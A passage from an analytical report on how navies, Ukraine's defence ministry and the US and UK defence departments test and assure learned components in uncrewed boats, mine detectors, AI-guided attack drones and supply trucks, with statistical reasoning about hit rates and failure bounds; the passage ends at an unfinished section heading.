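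Spayne and colleagues propose a third category, "safe to operate itself safely", with data science specialists to assess it. This would make somebody clearly responsible for the learned component, and could operate alongside the ministry's wider policy on dependable AI. But it would not reduce the number of encounters needed to support a claim, and they accept that some autonomous systems will never qualify.

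### How navies test

In summer 2026 seven companies began sea trials for the US Navy's medium uncrewed vessel programme. The Navy had asked for ships that could travel 2,500 nautical miles at 25 knots, in waves of up to about eight feet, carrying up to 25 tonnes of cargo. The Maritime Executive's *Prototype Warfare* (2026) reports that companies completing the demonstrations, due to end in December, will receive $15 million and may compete for production orders.

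A voyage of 2,500 nautical miles at 25 knots takes 100 hours. After one such voyage succeeds, someone with no prior opinion about the failure rate should estimate the chance of completing a 30-day (720-hour) mission without a failure at 100/(100 + 720), or 12%. To be 95% confident that the chance of success is at least 90%, the Navy would need about 28 consecutive 30-day missions without a failure. It can reasonably accept fewer for diesel engines, because engineers have long experience of how they wear out, but it has no comparable experience with a new detector.

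An endurance voyage may also barely test the detector. If the vessel meets 20 boats in 100 hours and detects every one, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is still 14%. The Navy therefore needs separate trials in crowded water, with small boats that approach from planned directions in poor visibility.

HII reports that its December 2025 sea tests included government-led assessments of autonomy and tests in degraded conditions. The government's role is a good sign because its testers are more independent than the builder's own staff. MarineLink reports that the vessels met the programme's technical objectives, but this is too little information to estimate a failure rate.

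In July 2026 the U.S. Navy steered an explosive-laden drone boat into the *Peleliu*, a decommissioned assault ship, and blew a substantial hole in its hull, according to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy Tests Out Drone Bomb Boat for the First Time* (2026). The strike is good evidence that the weapon works, but an empty ship hundreds of feet long is an easy target for a detector.

*Robotic Autonomous Systems* (2026), by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, is based on a classified report of March 2025 and interviews with over 200 officials. The auditors blame slow progress on leadership changes, separate organisations for air, surface and undersea systems, and a habit of finalising requirements too early. They say early requirements hurt two large programmes, the Large Unmanned Surface Vessel and the Extra Large Unmanned Undersea Vehicle. Defense Daily's *GAO Says Navy To Merge MUSV and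 LUSV Programs* reports that the Navy might never make the undersea vehicle a regular programme because of delays.

GAO recommends shorter cycles of design, testing and user feedback. Shorter cycles are a good way to learn what sailors need, but each one can change the software and so require new evidence. In a separate review of shipbuilding published in January 2026, GAO found that the Navy had no cohesive plan for investing in digital tools for operational testing. Without such tools, faster development could leave more of the software untested.

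### The drone boat mishaps of 2025

Two accidents in US Navy tests drew attention to these weaknesses. Dawn's *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025), a Reuters report, describes a July 2025 test off California with boats from Saronic and BlackSea. One boat stalled, and another ran into it while officials were trying to fix a software fault. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) adds that the moving boat was travelling fast and hit a wave just before the impact.

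Weeks earlier, a BlackSea vessel suddenly accelerated while a support boat was towing it. The support boat capsized and its captain went into the water. Rescuers recovered him, and he declined medical attention.

An anonymous source with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents involved software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. The source did not mention a learned component. OECD's *US Navy's Autonomous Drone Fleet Faces AI Failures and Accidents During Testing* (2025), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, calls the malfunctions "AI-related". That label could mislead readers, because autonomy software can fail even when no learned component is at fault.

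The towing accident is easier to interpret because object recognition is irrelevant to whether a boat under tow should start its engine. A reliable engine cut-off and a rule to use it before towing would have been a sensible protection, whatever software sent the command.

The collision is harder to explain because the moving boat should ideally have detected the stalled one. Investigators would need its logs to distinguish between several possible failures:

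| Type of failure | What the logs would show |
|---|---|
| Learned perception | The camera recorded the stalled boat, but the detector did not report it |
| Communications | The detector reported the boat, but the steering software never received the message |
| Machinery | The steering software ordered a turn, but the boat did not respond |
| Procedure | Someone had turned off collision avoidance or sent the boat into an area that should have been closed |

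More than one of these may have happened at once. Retraining the detector would help only with the perception failure, and the source's account suggests that communications deserve attention first. Reuters also reports that, after the accidents, the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, paused a contract of nearly $20 million with L3Harris, a supplier of autonomy software. The DIU has not said that L3Harris's software caused the accidents.

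### Retraining underwater detectors

Underwater vehicles give the clearest example of frequent retraining. The US Navy uses learned models on them to recognise mines and other threats. Alex Campbell of the DIU, quoted by Navy supplier Latent AI, says the floor of the Red Sea looks different from the ocean floor off Hawaii. A model trained on one may therefore do badly on the other, and an enemy can also change how its mines look. Recognition gets worse in complex surroundings, according to Navy SBIR's *Automatic Target Recognition (ATR) in Complex Underwater Environments*, a call for research proposals.

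In 2022 the Navy and the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) began Project AMMO to deal with models that were inaccurate and slow to adapt, according to Verdict (2024). Five companies built software to track, retrain and redeploy the models. Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs* reports that an exercise in autumn 2023 showed that updates could take a few days instead of six months, a 97% reduction. ExecutiveBiz reports that the companies' tools then moved into production.

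The 97% figure measures speed, not accuracy. Suppose the Navy retrains a model for a new stretch of seabed and tests it on 30 known targets there. If the model finds all 30, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is still about 10%. To support a claim of less than one miss in 100, the Navy would need 300 targets, which would be hard to find or lay in a few days. Engineers can quickly rerun tests on stored images from other seas, and they should, because retraining may make the model worse there. But those tests provide little evidence about the new seabed.

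DNV's *AssuranceOps* (2026) argues that automated retraining and monitoring are essential but insufficient where failures have serious consequences. DNV sells assurance services, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but AMLAS supports it. A move to a new sea changes the operating environment, so engineers have to revisit the scope and the data requirements as well as the model. *An Updatable Process to Assess Human Interaction with Artificial Intelligence* (Post, Woods and IJtsma, 2025) adds that a safety case written at design time may fall short in operation because of mistaken assumptions about how people will work with the system. After an update, for example, operators may keep trusting the model in conditions where it now performs worse.

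Keeping the old model may be no safer than updating it. There is no evidence that the old model works in the new sea either, and it may miss a type of mine that the enemy has just introduced. The Navy could run both models on the same sonar data for a while and have people examine every object on which the models disagree. This would catch many of the new model's mistakes before it took over, but it would not reveal mines that both models miss.

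Ordinary monitoring does not reveal those mines either. When a vehicle misses a mine, it reports a clear seabed, and the error may go unnoticed until a ship passes over. The Navy could lay dummy mines at recorded positions in the area and check whether each new version finds them. Ten passes over 30 dummies would give 300 detection attempts, but these would be worth fewer than 300 independent trials because the dummies and the seabed would be the same each time.

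## Ukraine's drones with learned terminal guidance

Ukraine's forces fly small attack drones whose software can finish an attack after the pilot loses contact. A learned component does part of the *terminal guidance*, which means steering a weapon over the last stretch to its target. Ukrainian developers update their software during a war and find out from combat whether it works, whereas the US Navy tested fast retraining of its mine detectors in an exercise. Most of the drones destroy themselves when they hit, which is one possible argument for requiring less assurance of them than of a ship or a fighter.

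### Why jamming created the demand

Most of these aircraft are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers by watching live video from an onboard camera. A jammer can overwhelm the radio link between pilot and drone with noise. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a report by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes Russian jammers that protect a radius of 200 to 300 metres around a valuable target. A pilot may therefore lose control in the last seconds of a flight. Hills and buildings can also block the signal, and Ukrainian jammers sometimes disrupt Ukrainian drones.

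Moving targets are hard to hit even with a working link. CSIS puts the signal delay at two to three seconds, in which a truck travelling at 50 km/h covers about 30 to 40 metres.

If software takes over before a drone reaches the jammer, the drone can finish its attack without radio. The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes an attack on warehouses near the village of Borysivka, where Russian jammers had stopped two ordinary drones. The third, a Bumblebee from a venture led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, lost its signal on the way down but still hit the building.

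Jamming alone does not make learned guidance necessary. Some Ukrainian drones trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming cannot affect, so a pilot can steer them all the way to the target.

### What the software does

Usually, the pilot flies the drone towards the target, selects it on the screen and hands control to the software, which follows the target from one video frame to the next and steers towards it. CSIS describes a product in which one algorithm tracks the target, another flies the drone, and a neural network refines the target's outline. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, from the Institute for the Study of War, lists target locking and homing among the specific, predictable tasks that suit machine learning on a small drone.

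A drone can follow an object without judging what it is. The New York Times reports that during a test by the Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics, the pilot turned the drone around, and his screen briefly showed an option to lock on to the van he was sitting in. He steered the drone away. He alone was responsible for deciding whether an object was a proper target.

Some products also recognise targets. CSIS describes one that can identify tanks, trucks, infantry and civilian cars from a kilometre away. The Hornet drone is apparently more autonomous. Experts told the BBC that crews launch Hornets towards an area over 100 miles away, where the software finds and tracks Russian vehicles (Teslova, 2026, *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*). In Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*, George Barros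 of the Institute for the Study of War says the Hornet can select its own target.

Ukraine's defence ministry says that a human still decides on each strike. With the Hornet, that decision may be to attack whatever the software finds in an area. This requires more evidence about the software, regardless of how rules on human judgement over force treat it, because the software must identify objects correctly as well as track them.

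### Trials, purchases and updates

In September 2026, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence and Brave1, a government-backed defence technology cluster, tested guidance products from seven companies. The ministry calls it the first large-scale test of the technology under a single scenario in *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Teams had up to three attempts and needed two hits. Six of the seven passed, and the ministry recommended their products for purchase.

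A drone that hits with probability p on each attempt passes this test with probability

3p² − 2p³.

A product with a hit rate of 20% passes about 10% of the time, one with a hit rate of 50% passes half the time, and one with a hit rate of 80% passes about 90% of the time. Two hits in three attempts are compatible, at the 95% level, with a hit rate as low as 14%, roughly what CSIS reports for ordinary pilots without the function. The result for all seven products together is more informative, because if each had a hit rate of only 50%, the chance of six or more passing would be one in sixteen.

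The moving target made the test useful because earlier accounts disagreed about whether the drones could hit one. Manufacturers told CSIS that their products could hit vehicles travelling at 64 or 80 km/h, while Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* said that AI drones could not yet hit moving trucks. Having the pilot let go of the controls also reproduced the main effect of jamming. But the ministry's account mentions no decoys, smoke or other traffic, any of which might make the software follow the wrong object.

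The next step is codification, which gives a product an official catalogue entry so that the military can buy it in quantity. CSIS reports that Ukraine is codifying guidance modules separately from the drones that carry them. This speeds up buying, although one supplier needed several weeks to a month to fit its module to a new drone. LB.ua's *Міноборони протестувало нове покоління FPV-дронів* (2026) reports that the defence ministry has since simplified codification, that it directs 80% of resources to products that battlefield data show to be effective, and that it tests each class of drone by a different method.

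Units give feedback by choosing what to buy. Brave1 runs an online market where they can order equipment directly, and in September 2026 it offered 46 AI products, according to LB.ua's *У Brave1 розповіли як тестують донаведення дронів на рухомі наземні цілі* (2026). Feedback through purchases, like payment by results for CCA software, exposes frequent faults much better than rare ones, such as an occasional strike on the wrong vehicle.

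Developers update the software often. Early versions of NORDA's module could guide a drone for 400 metres, and by the fifth version, in summer 2025, the range was 2,000 metres. CSIS says developers also retrain recognition models on new combat data because both armies use decoys and camouflage. Retraining helps against distribution shift, but a total of combat hits may include hits by several versions of the software.

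### The reported hit rates

CSIS reports that autonomous guidance raises the hit rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. These figures come from interviews with Ukrainian officials, operators and manufacturers, not from published flight logs, and the manufacturers have a commercial interest in the technology. GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia* cites an unnamed official who told Reuters in 2024 that the hit rate for manually piloted drones had fallen to 30–50%.

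Reported hit rates differ even more widely for the HX-2, an attack drone from Helsing, the German company behind the Centaur agent. Militarnyi's *WELT*, which summarises an investigation by the German newspaper of that name, says a Ukrainian document recorded hits in five of 14 cases. Defence Industry Europe's *Helsing challenges Bloomberg claims, says Ukraine expanding HX-2 orders* gives the company's figure of close to 100% in military tests in Germany, the United Kingdom and Kenya.

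| Source | Drones | Hit rate | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS | Manual | 10–20% | Interviews |
| CSIS | Manual, highly skilled pilots | 30–50% | Interviews |
| GZERO Media | Manual | 30–50% | One unnamed official |
| CSIS | With autonomous guidance | 70–80% | Interviews |
| Militarnyi | HX-2 in Ukraine | 36% | 14 cases in a Ukrainian document |
| Defence Industry Europe | HX-2 outside Ukraine | Close to 100% | Helsing's account of military tests |

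The size of the improvement depends on the pilot. A 70–80% success rate with guidance would be 3.5 to 8 times the lower manual range, but only about 1.4 to 2.7 times a highly skilled pilot's rate. Technicians told The New York Times that AI-enhanced weapons tend to be brittle and less accurate than those under skilled human control. Both accounts could be true if skilled pilots do better with a clear signal and the software does better under jamming.

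The figures may also measure different things. Suppose a unit launches 100 drones. Forty crash or lose their link before the pilot finds a target, and 45 of the other 60 hit after the software takes over. The hit rate is 75% per takeover but 45% per launch, and neither CSIS nor the manufacturers specify which they mean. A "hit" is also loosely defined, because current guidance aims for what operators call a reasonable radius, so a drone might reach a tank without striking where it would do much damage.

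Selection also biases the hit rate. RBC-Ukraine's *Дрон сам находит и уничтожает цель* reports that military users decide when to use the function on a mission. The hit rate will overstate the function's performance if they use it mainly on clear, isolated targets, and understate it if they save it for the most heavily jammed ones. In a fair comparison, the same crews would attack similar targets and use the function almost at random.

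### What went wrong with the HX-2

If the cases were independent, five hits in 14 give a 95% confidence interval of 13% to 65%. That interval is below the 70–80% hit rate CSIS reports for guided drones, but it includes nearly all the rates in the table for manual ones. Fourteen cases are also very few compared with the 6,000 HX-2s that DW says the company announced for Ukraine.

Militarnyi lists unstable video, limited ability to acquire targets and awkward touch controls among the causes, and says that most were unrelated to Russian air defences. Of these three, only target acquisition might be a weakness in the learned software. Kyiv Post, citing Bloomberg, reports that a German defence ministry presentation said only 25% of HX-2s could launch in front-line tests by one regiment. Failed launches provide no evidence about the drone's guidance. If the two figures applied to the same batch,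 and the 14 cases were the drones that launched, only 9% of the batch would have hit anything.

Bloomberg's sources also said that jamming near the front cut the link to operators, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine pauses further orders of German Helsing drones after test problems* (2026). Terminal guidance cannot help if the pilot loses the video before choosing a target. Helsing rejected the claim of frequent launch failures. Helsing (2026) added that more than six units had asked for the HX-2 and that the unit that tested it wanted over 1,000 more. Those requests are some evidence that crews find the drone useful, but they do not show how often it hits its target.

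### What combat use can show

In combat, drones face real jamming and camouflage, which the enemy changes when the drones start to succeed. A test range can only imitate these conditions. By contrast, NORDA's demonstration for The New York Times took place in daylight, over open fields, against one slow vehicle.

A manufacturer's pamphlet claimed more than 1,000 combat flights for the Bumblebee by spring 2025. A complete record of 1,000 independent launches would establish the hit rate to within about three percentage points. Measuring a hit rate takes far fewer flights than putting an upper limit on the rate of a rare failure, so the main shortage is of records. The Ukrainian ministry must have some, since it uses battlefield data to decide what to buy, but it has published little. It says that successful AI-guided strikes increased tenfold between January and September 2026, which could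 mean better software or ten times as many attempts.

Good records are hard to make because the software matters most when the radio link has failed. The drone then sends no video of the part of the flight that would test the software, and the explosion destroys the onboard computer. At Borysivka, a second drone filmed the Bumblebee hitting an outside wall, but nobody could tell whether it had harmed any soldiers. NORDA's chief operating officer likewise acknowledged in 2024 that strikes could not always be visually confirmed, according to the Christian Science Monitor. Reuters' *Ukrainian drone pilots look to AI for battlefield edge* (2025) describes a 20-kilometre strike on "what appeared to be a Russian tank", which the pilot is certain he could not have made without the guidance.

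When a drone disappears, its software may have lost the target, or the drone may have flown into a net or run out of battery. Developers who don't know the cause cannot tell whether retraining would help. Successes are easier to find because units post them online. The 13 Hornet videos that Modern Ghana discusses are all posts of this kind showing strikes, so a failure rate cannot be calculated from them.

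Strikes on the wrong people may never be counted. A hit rate measures how often drones reach the chosen object, so it would rise if a drone hit a farmer's van that the crew had mistaken for an army van. Many strikes also happen in Russian-held territory, where Ukrainian investigators cannot visit the scene. The lack of a figure is therefore not evidence that such strikes are rare.

### Whether an expendable drone needs less assurance

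CSIS observes that for expendable drones, low cost often matters more than highly customised software. A similar argument applies to assurance, because a crew expects to lose the drone whether it hits or misses, so a software fault wastes one cheap machine. On CSIS's figures, guidance cuts the drones needed per target from eight or nine to one or two, so even a much less effective product would be worth having. Outnumbered soldiers also have to fight without the guidance while it is being tested.

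This argument is convincing for the vehicle itself, because nobody is on board and a fault that destroys one drone in ten only raises the price of each hit. The argument will weaken if developers build drones that drop a bomb and return, as one company CSIS interviewed hopes to do.

A failed mission can do much more harm than the loss of the drone. If a supply truck escapes, the crew can try again, but it must stay within reach of Russian drones to do so. If the target is a gun that is shelling Ukrainian troops, the gun keeps firing. Sending more drones is a good remedy only when they fail independently. If five drones each have an independent 50% chance of hitting, the chance of at least one hit is 97%. But if the enemy finds a camouflage pattern that their shared software cannot follow, all five will probably miss. NORDA alone had supplied more than 50,000 modules by the end of 2025, so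 one such weakness could affect a large part of the front.

The argument fails for bystanders. A drone that hits the wrong car does the same harm whatever its price, and low prices increase the total risk because an army can afford to launch more drones. Breaking Defense (2025) calculated that Ukraine's estimated goal for that year would mean about a million AI-assisted drones. If one flight in 10,000 struck the wrong people, a million flights would do so 100 times.

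A human who selects the target removes some of this risk, but the software can still switch to a similar object, and without a link nobody can call off the attack. A longer guidance range protects the drone from jamming but makes these problems worse, because a bus, for example, has more time to drive between the drone and its target. At 20 metres per second, a drone takes 20 seconds to cover 400 metres and 100 seconds to cover 2,000.

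The risk is greater when software searches for targets itself. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warns that an error on a 200-kilometre autonomous flight could endanger friendly forces or civilians. In Euromaidan Press' *Two targets and ammo with one drone*, a drone commander says that his crew's targets 50 to 150 kilometres behind the front are mostly trucks and passenger cars. The article does not say that his drones use learned guidance, but software searching the same area would have to distinguish military cars from civilian ones. To support a claim of fewer than one wrong strike in 1,000, testers would need 3,000 attacks without a wrong strike, in scenes that included civilian traffic. The September trial allowed at most 21 attempts across all seven products.

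Supporters can fairly reply that the alternatives also kill bystanders. Artillery shells miss, and a manually piloted drone that loses its signal crashes wherever it is. Guidance that reduced such harm would be worth using even if it were far from perfect. But finding out whether it does would require counts of wrongful strikes with and without the guidance, which the published hit rates don't include.

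How much evidence a drone needs therefore depends on what is around it when it flies. In June 2026 the ministry announced an interceptor system that automates 95% of the work of shooting down Shaheds, Russia's long-range attack drones, according to UNN's *Next-generation interceptors*. A Shahed has no crew, and there is little civilian air traffic over Ukraine that the software could mistake for one, though debris can still fall on people. The Hornet is as expendable as an interceptor, but it looks for targets on roads that civilians use.

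## What the US and UK defence departments require before fielding

The US and British defence departments ask for much more evidence than Ukraine's defence ministry before their forces can use a system with a learned component. The Ukrainian ministry recommended guidance products for purchase after each had hit a vehicle twice in up to three attempts. In the US, a directive covers autonomy in weapons, a guidebook covers testing during development and a manual covers operational testing. British programmes follow JSP 936, a policy on dependable AI, alongside the existing safety rules for military equipment. None of these documents sets a maximum failure rate for learned components.

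### The directive on autonomy in weapons

*DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) binds the whole US Department of Defense and covers a weapon from design to use. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Both definitions apply whether or not the software is learned.

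Ukraine's drones illustrate the directive's distinction between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons, although the directive does not bind Ukraine. Software that follows a truck the pilot has picked out on a screen would be semi-autonomous. A Hornet that searches an area for Russian vehicles would be autonomous, even if a commander had ordered it to attack whatever its software found, because the directive does not count a general class of targets, such as a model of tank, as a specific group.

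Most autonomous weapons need two senior reviews, one before formal development and one before fielding, which means making the weapon available for operations rather than tests, exercises or experiments. The department's head of policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon both times, joined by the head of research before development and the head of acquisition before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are some supervised systems that defend bases, crewed platforms or uncrewed vehicles against incoming weapons. The missile shots from Collaborative Combat Aircraft would probably count as semi-autonomous, at least where a human chose the target and gave the order.

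Before development, the reviewers check that the design limits attacks to the time and area the commander intends and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. They also check that a test plan exists. Before fielding, they need results from tests under realistic conditions, including likely enemy countermeasures, and a way to monitor changes in the environment and the input data. Weapons that are exempt from senior review must still go through rigorous testing.

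Developers must also show that they can reprogram the system quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. This encourages fast retraining, but any further changes after operational testing must be tested to check that they have not degraded critical safety features. An approved weapon needs a new senior review only if its algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings "substantially differ" from what the reviewers approved. This criterion is difficult to apply to a neural network, because retraining can change every parameter with little effect on behaviour, or change only a few and cause a new error.

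The directive does not specify how reliable a weapon must be. It describes minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and requires the head of research to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. The same official oversees "concrete, testable requirements for all non-AI elements" of a weapon. For AI, the corresponding task is to turn the department's ethical principles into testable requirements, which is much harder.

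Scharre (2023), of the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that the earlier version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 required testing to "ensure" that weapons worked as intended, while the 2023 version requires "sufficient confidence". He calls this a softer requirement. It is, but it is also more realistic, since no finite number of tests can ensure that a weapon will work. Its weakness is that nobody has said how much confidence is sufficient.

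Outsiders cannot tell how strict the senior reviews are. In 2019 the Congressional Research Service knew of no weapon that had gone through one (cited in Human Rights Watch, 2023), and in January 2023 a defence official declined to tell civil society groups whether any had. Breaking Defense reports that experts thought the 2023 revision made the process clearer, with a flowchart and a working group to help officials, but added no major new limits. The deputy secretary can waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need, but this waiver does not cover the directive's testing requirements.

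### Guidance for testing during development

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers systems that operate with little or no involvement from a human operator. Testers can usually rely on a person at the controls to handle the unexpected, but for these systems they have to test how the software handles it. The guidebook is advisory, so a programme team can choose other methods.

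The same office has published a guidebook on AI-enabled systems, which it describes as "recommended practices" (quoted in Inside Unmanned Systems' *A Decisive Shift*). The office acknowledges that tools for testing AI are still emerging, that traditional test designs may not work, and that testing must continue after fielding.

Suppliers have welcomed the guidebooks. Scott Sanders of Forterra, which makes software for driverless military vehicles, told the magazine that they move companies from "trust us" to "prove it". The directive does not require companies to prove their systems will work in every scenario, although the article claims it does, and Sanders himself says nobody can test AI exhaustively. He thinks proving reliability takes millions of test miles. By the 3/n bound, 3 million miles without a failure would support a claim of less than one failure in a million miles. Sanders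 also says the expense creates a "moat" around companies that can meet the standard, so established suppliers have a commercial reason to support demanding tests.

### The operational testing manual

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) binds programme managers and the armed services' operational test agencies. It covers unarmed systems as well as weapons. Many of the general operational testing procedures it refers to are in *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024), which took effect on the same day.

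The manual's most useful rules concern data. Developers train the model on one set of data and adjust its settings using another. They share a third set with the testers, so that both sides measure the model in the same way. The testers keep a fourth set to themselves so that developers can't tune the model to it. This set must contain no examples from the other three, and it must include unfamiliar conditions as well as ones like those in training.

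A detector can still pass a test on withheld data by luck. If it must find at least 98% of the people in 1,000 withheld scenes and its true detection rate is 97%, it has about a 3% chance of passing. According to the manual, repeated training on the same data can produce different models. If a supplier submitted ten models with that 97% rate, and their results varied independently, at least one would have about a 29% chance of passing. Testers can guard against this by counting attempts and confirming a pass on a second withheld set.

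Programmes must also give testers access to the training data and the model's technical specifications. A *model card* records a model's purpose, performance and limits, and a *data card* records where its data came from and how people labelled it. The test plan must state how often the developers retrain the model. These documents would have filled many of the gaps in public accounts of Collaborative Combat Aircraft and RACER.

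The manual focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and describes it as the most mature area for operational testing. It does not apply to reinforcement learning or generative AI, though the department plans to extend it when test procedures for those methods mature. The exclusion is reasonable, but the AlphaDogfight agents, Centaur and some of the software on the XQ-58 drones were developed using reinforcement learning. A test agency would have to adapt the manual or devise its own procedures for these systems.

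Even for supervised learning, the test agency has to decide what counts as enough testing. The manual suggests measuring how much the test data differ from the training data and how closely they match the environment where troops will use the system, but it gives no target for either.

### A supply truck under the American rules

A hypothetical truck carries ammunition between two camps with nobody on board. A neural network trained on labelled images detects people and other obstacles, and conventional software applies the brakes. The rules for the truck depend heavily on whether it has a gun.

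| Version of the truck | Directive 3000.09 | US senior reviews | US testing manual | UK JSP 936 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unarmed | Does not apply | None | Applies | Applies |
| Gun fires at targets a remote operator selects | Applies | None | Applies | Applies |
| Gun selects its own targets | Applies | Two, unless a defensive exemption covers it | Applies | Applies |

Adding a gun brings the truck under the directive, although the obstacle detector and the danger to a soldier lying in the grass have not changed. Even then, the directive mainly covers the use of force against the wrong people, which does not include running someone over by accident. The evidence about the truck's driving therefore has to come from the testing manual and from the US military's general standard for system safety, under which the more serious a risk is, the more senior the official who must accept it.

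Testers would first have to decide which scenes to include in the withheld data. Suppose the network misses 1% of people in familiar scenes and 20% in unfamiliar ones. If unfamiliar scenes make up a tenth of the data, it misses 2.9% of people overall. If they make up half, it misses 10.5%. With a limit of 5%, the truck would pass the first test and fail the second with the same network. The right mix depends on where the army will send the truck, and the army may not know that until a war starts.

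The manual also mentions combinatorial testing, which checks interactions between conditions without trying every combination. If testers choose four settings for each of five conditions (light, weather, vegetation, ground and the person's posture), there are 1,024 combinations. Sixteen carefully chosen tests can include every pair of settings, such as dusk and tall grass, but only a quarter of the three-way combinations, so they would probably leave out a person lying in tall grass at dusk.

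This technique works well for conventional software, where a combination that triggers a fault usually triggers it every time. But a network might miss a person in one patch of tall grass and detect the same person in the next. If it misses half the people in some combination of conditions, a single test has a 50% chance of finding nothing wrong. Testers would need many scenes for each combination, and there is no accepted rule for how many to use or which combinations matter.

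After the truck enters service, its programme manager must decide what would trigger new operational tests. A new camera is an obvious trigger, but a gradual change from summer to autumn is less obvious. The manual requires testers to enable "timely detection of data drift" but sets no threshold for how much drift matters.

### The same truck under JSP 936

JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, dates from November 2024 and covers AI throughout the UK Ministry of Defence, so it applies to the truck whether or not it carries a gun. British policy also rules out weapons that select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement", a further restriction that the version that chooses its own targets would face.

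Under JSP 936, the ministry's main organisations appoint Responsible AI Senior Officers, who are accountable for how their organisations apply the ministry's ethical principles for AI. Project teams assess a system's ethical risks and refer serious risks to more senior people. They also document the system's purpose, data and testing in proportion to the risk.

The policy does not replace the safety case. Existing defence safety rules make a named senior person, the duty holder, responsible for risks to life from an activity. In the truck's safety case, the developers might argue that it can stop for anyone in its path, in daylight, at up to 30 km/h. They could use AMLAS to organise the evidence about the network, while other parts of the case would cover the brakes, the radio link and the training of the troops who load the truck.

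The duty holder must be satisfied that the risk is tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. The second condition means any further safety measure would cost far more than the reduction in risk is worth. It requires some idea of how large the risk is, but not a universal threshold.

If the truck detects all 3,000 people in its tests, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is one in 1,000, though the true rate could be one in 100,000. Over ten years, a fleet of 50 trucks that each meet 100 people a year would then miss between 0.5 and 50 people on average. Adding infrared cameras would cost £1 million for the fleet. If the cameras caught every miss, that would be £20,000 per miss at the higher rate and £2 million at the lower. The duty holder would almost certainly have to fit the cameras at £20,000 per miss and might reasonably decline at £2 million, and the test results are consistent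 with both.

The main advantage of the British approach is that one document sets out the whole argument, and one person has to be satisfied with it. An assessor can object that the test images contain no autumn leaves, and the duty holder has to respond. American evidence about the truck would be spread across a test strategy, a safety assessment and the model's documents. However, the American manual is stricter about keeping test data away from developers, and a British assessor would do well to copy that rule.

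### What reviewers found

In 2023 a committee of the US National Academies examined how the Air Force tests AI and found that the service had not yet developed a standard, repeatable process. The committee recommended putting a general or senior civilian in charge of improving this testing. The operational testing manual, published the following year, addresses part of this criticism by standardising how programmes handle data and document models, but it does not standardise how much testing is enough.

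Most requirements describe what a system must do, but an autonomous system also needs *negative requirements*, which describe what it must never do. In *Managing the Development and Integration of AI-Based Mission Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, Fasano and Silva (2026) found that the department had no structured methods for developing, managing and testing these. They propose putting the prohibitions in a separate "sidecar" program that blocks forbidden actions. Developers could then update the mission software without changing the prohibitions, although they would still have to test each update against them.

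This is runtime assurance with a formal list of prohibitions, and it has the usual limitation. A sidecar could easily enforce a speed limit on the truck, but not "never drive at a person". Absolute prohibitions can also conflict. If a truck must never move with someone within five metres and must never stay in an area under fire, it has no permitted action when soldiers take cover behind it.

Fasano and Silva conclude that gradual changes to the existing process will not be enough. Their study reviews literature and cases and applies the proposed framework to a representative programme, but it tests no software, so it doesn't establish this conclusion. Engineers also have more methods for identifying prohibitions than the thesis implies. For example, the hazard analysis Murali uses for naval sensors produces constraints on unsafe behaviour. The larger gap is in showing that a learned component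 will satisfy those constraints.

CNAS (2025) recommends that programme offices, testers and operators agree on measures of performance early and keep revising them, because a model's technical scores may not reflect how the system performs in operations. Involving operators would help with the truck, since the troops know better than the engineers where people sleep or take cover near the road. But testers should fix the pass mark before they see the results, because revising it afterwards could turn a failure into a pass.

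Equipment is another constraint, as GAO's finding on the Navy's digital test tools suggests.

### Cuts to the operational test office

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation wrote the manual and oversees how the services apply it to major programmes. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff from 94 to 46 and end its contractor support. He said an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work, and the department expected to save more than $300 million a year. Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the decision reckless and warned that the office might no longer be able to oversee critical programmes properly.

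The services' own test agencies still run the tests, but the cuts reduced the number of people outside the services who check whether a test was hard enough. Independent checks are particularly valuable for learned components, because the rules leave so much to judgement. A service that wants a truck quickly has a reason to choose familiar scenes for the withheld data, and a reviewer without time to examine the data may not notice.

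The office also has new work, including writing procedures for reinforcement learning. The Department of Defense's directive requires it to set standards for collecting data on autonomous weapons after fielding, and developers now hope to update such systems weekly or even daily. Automated tests can reduce the workload, but people still have to decide what the tests should cover.

### The push for speed in 2026

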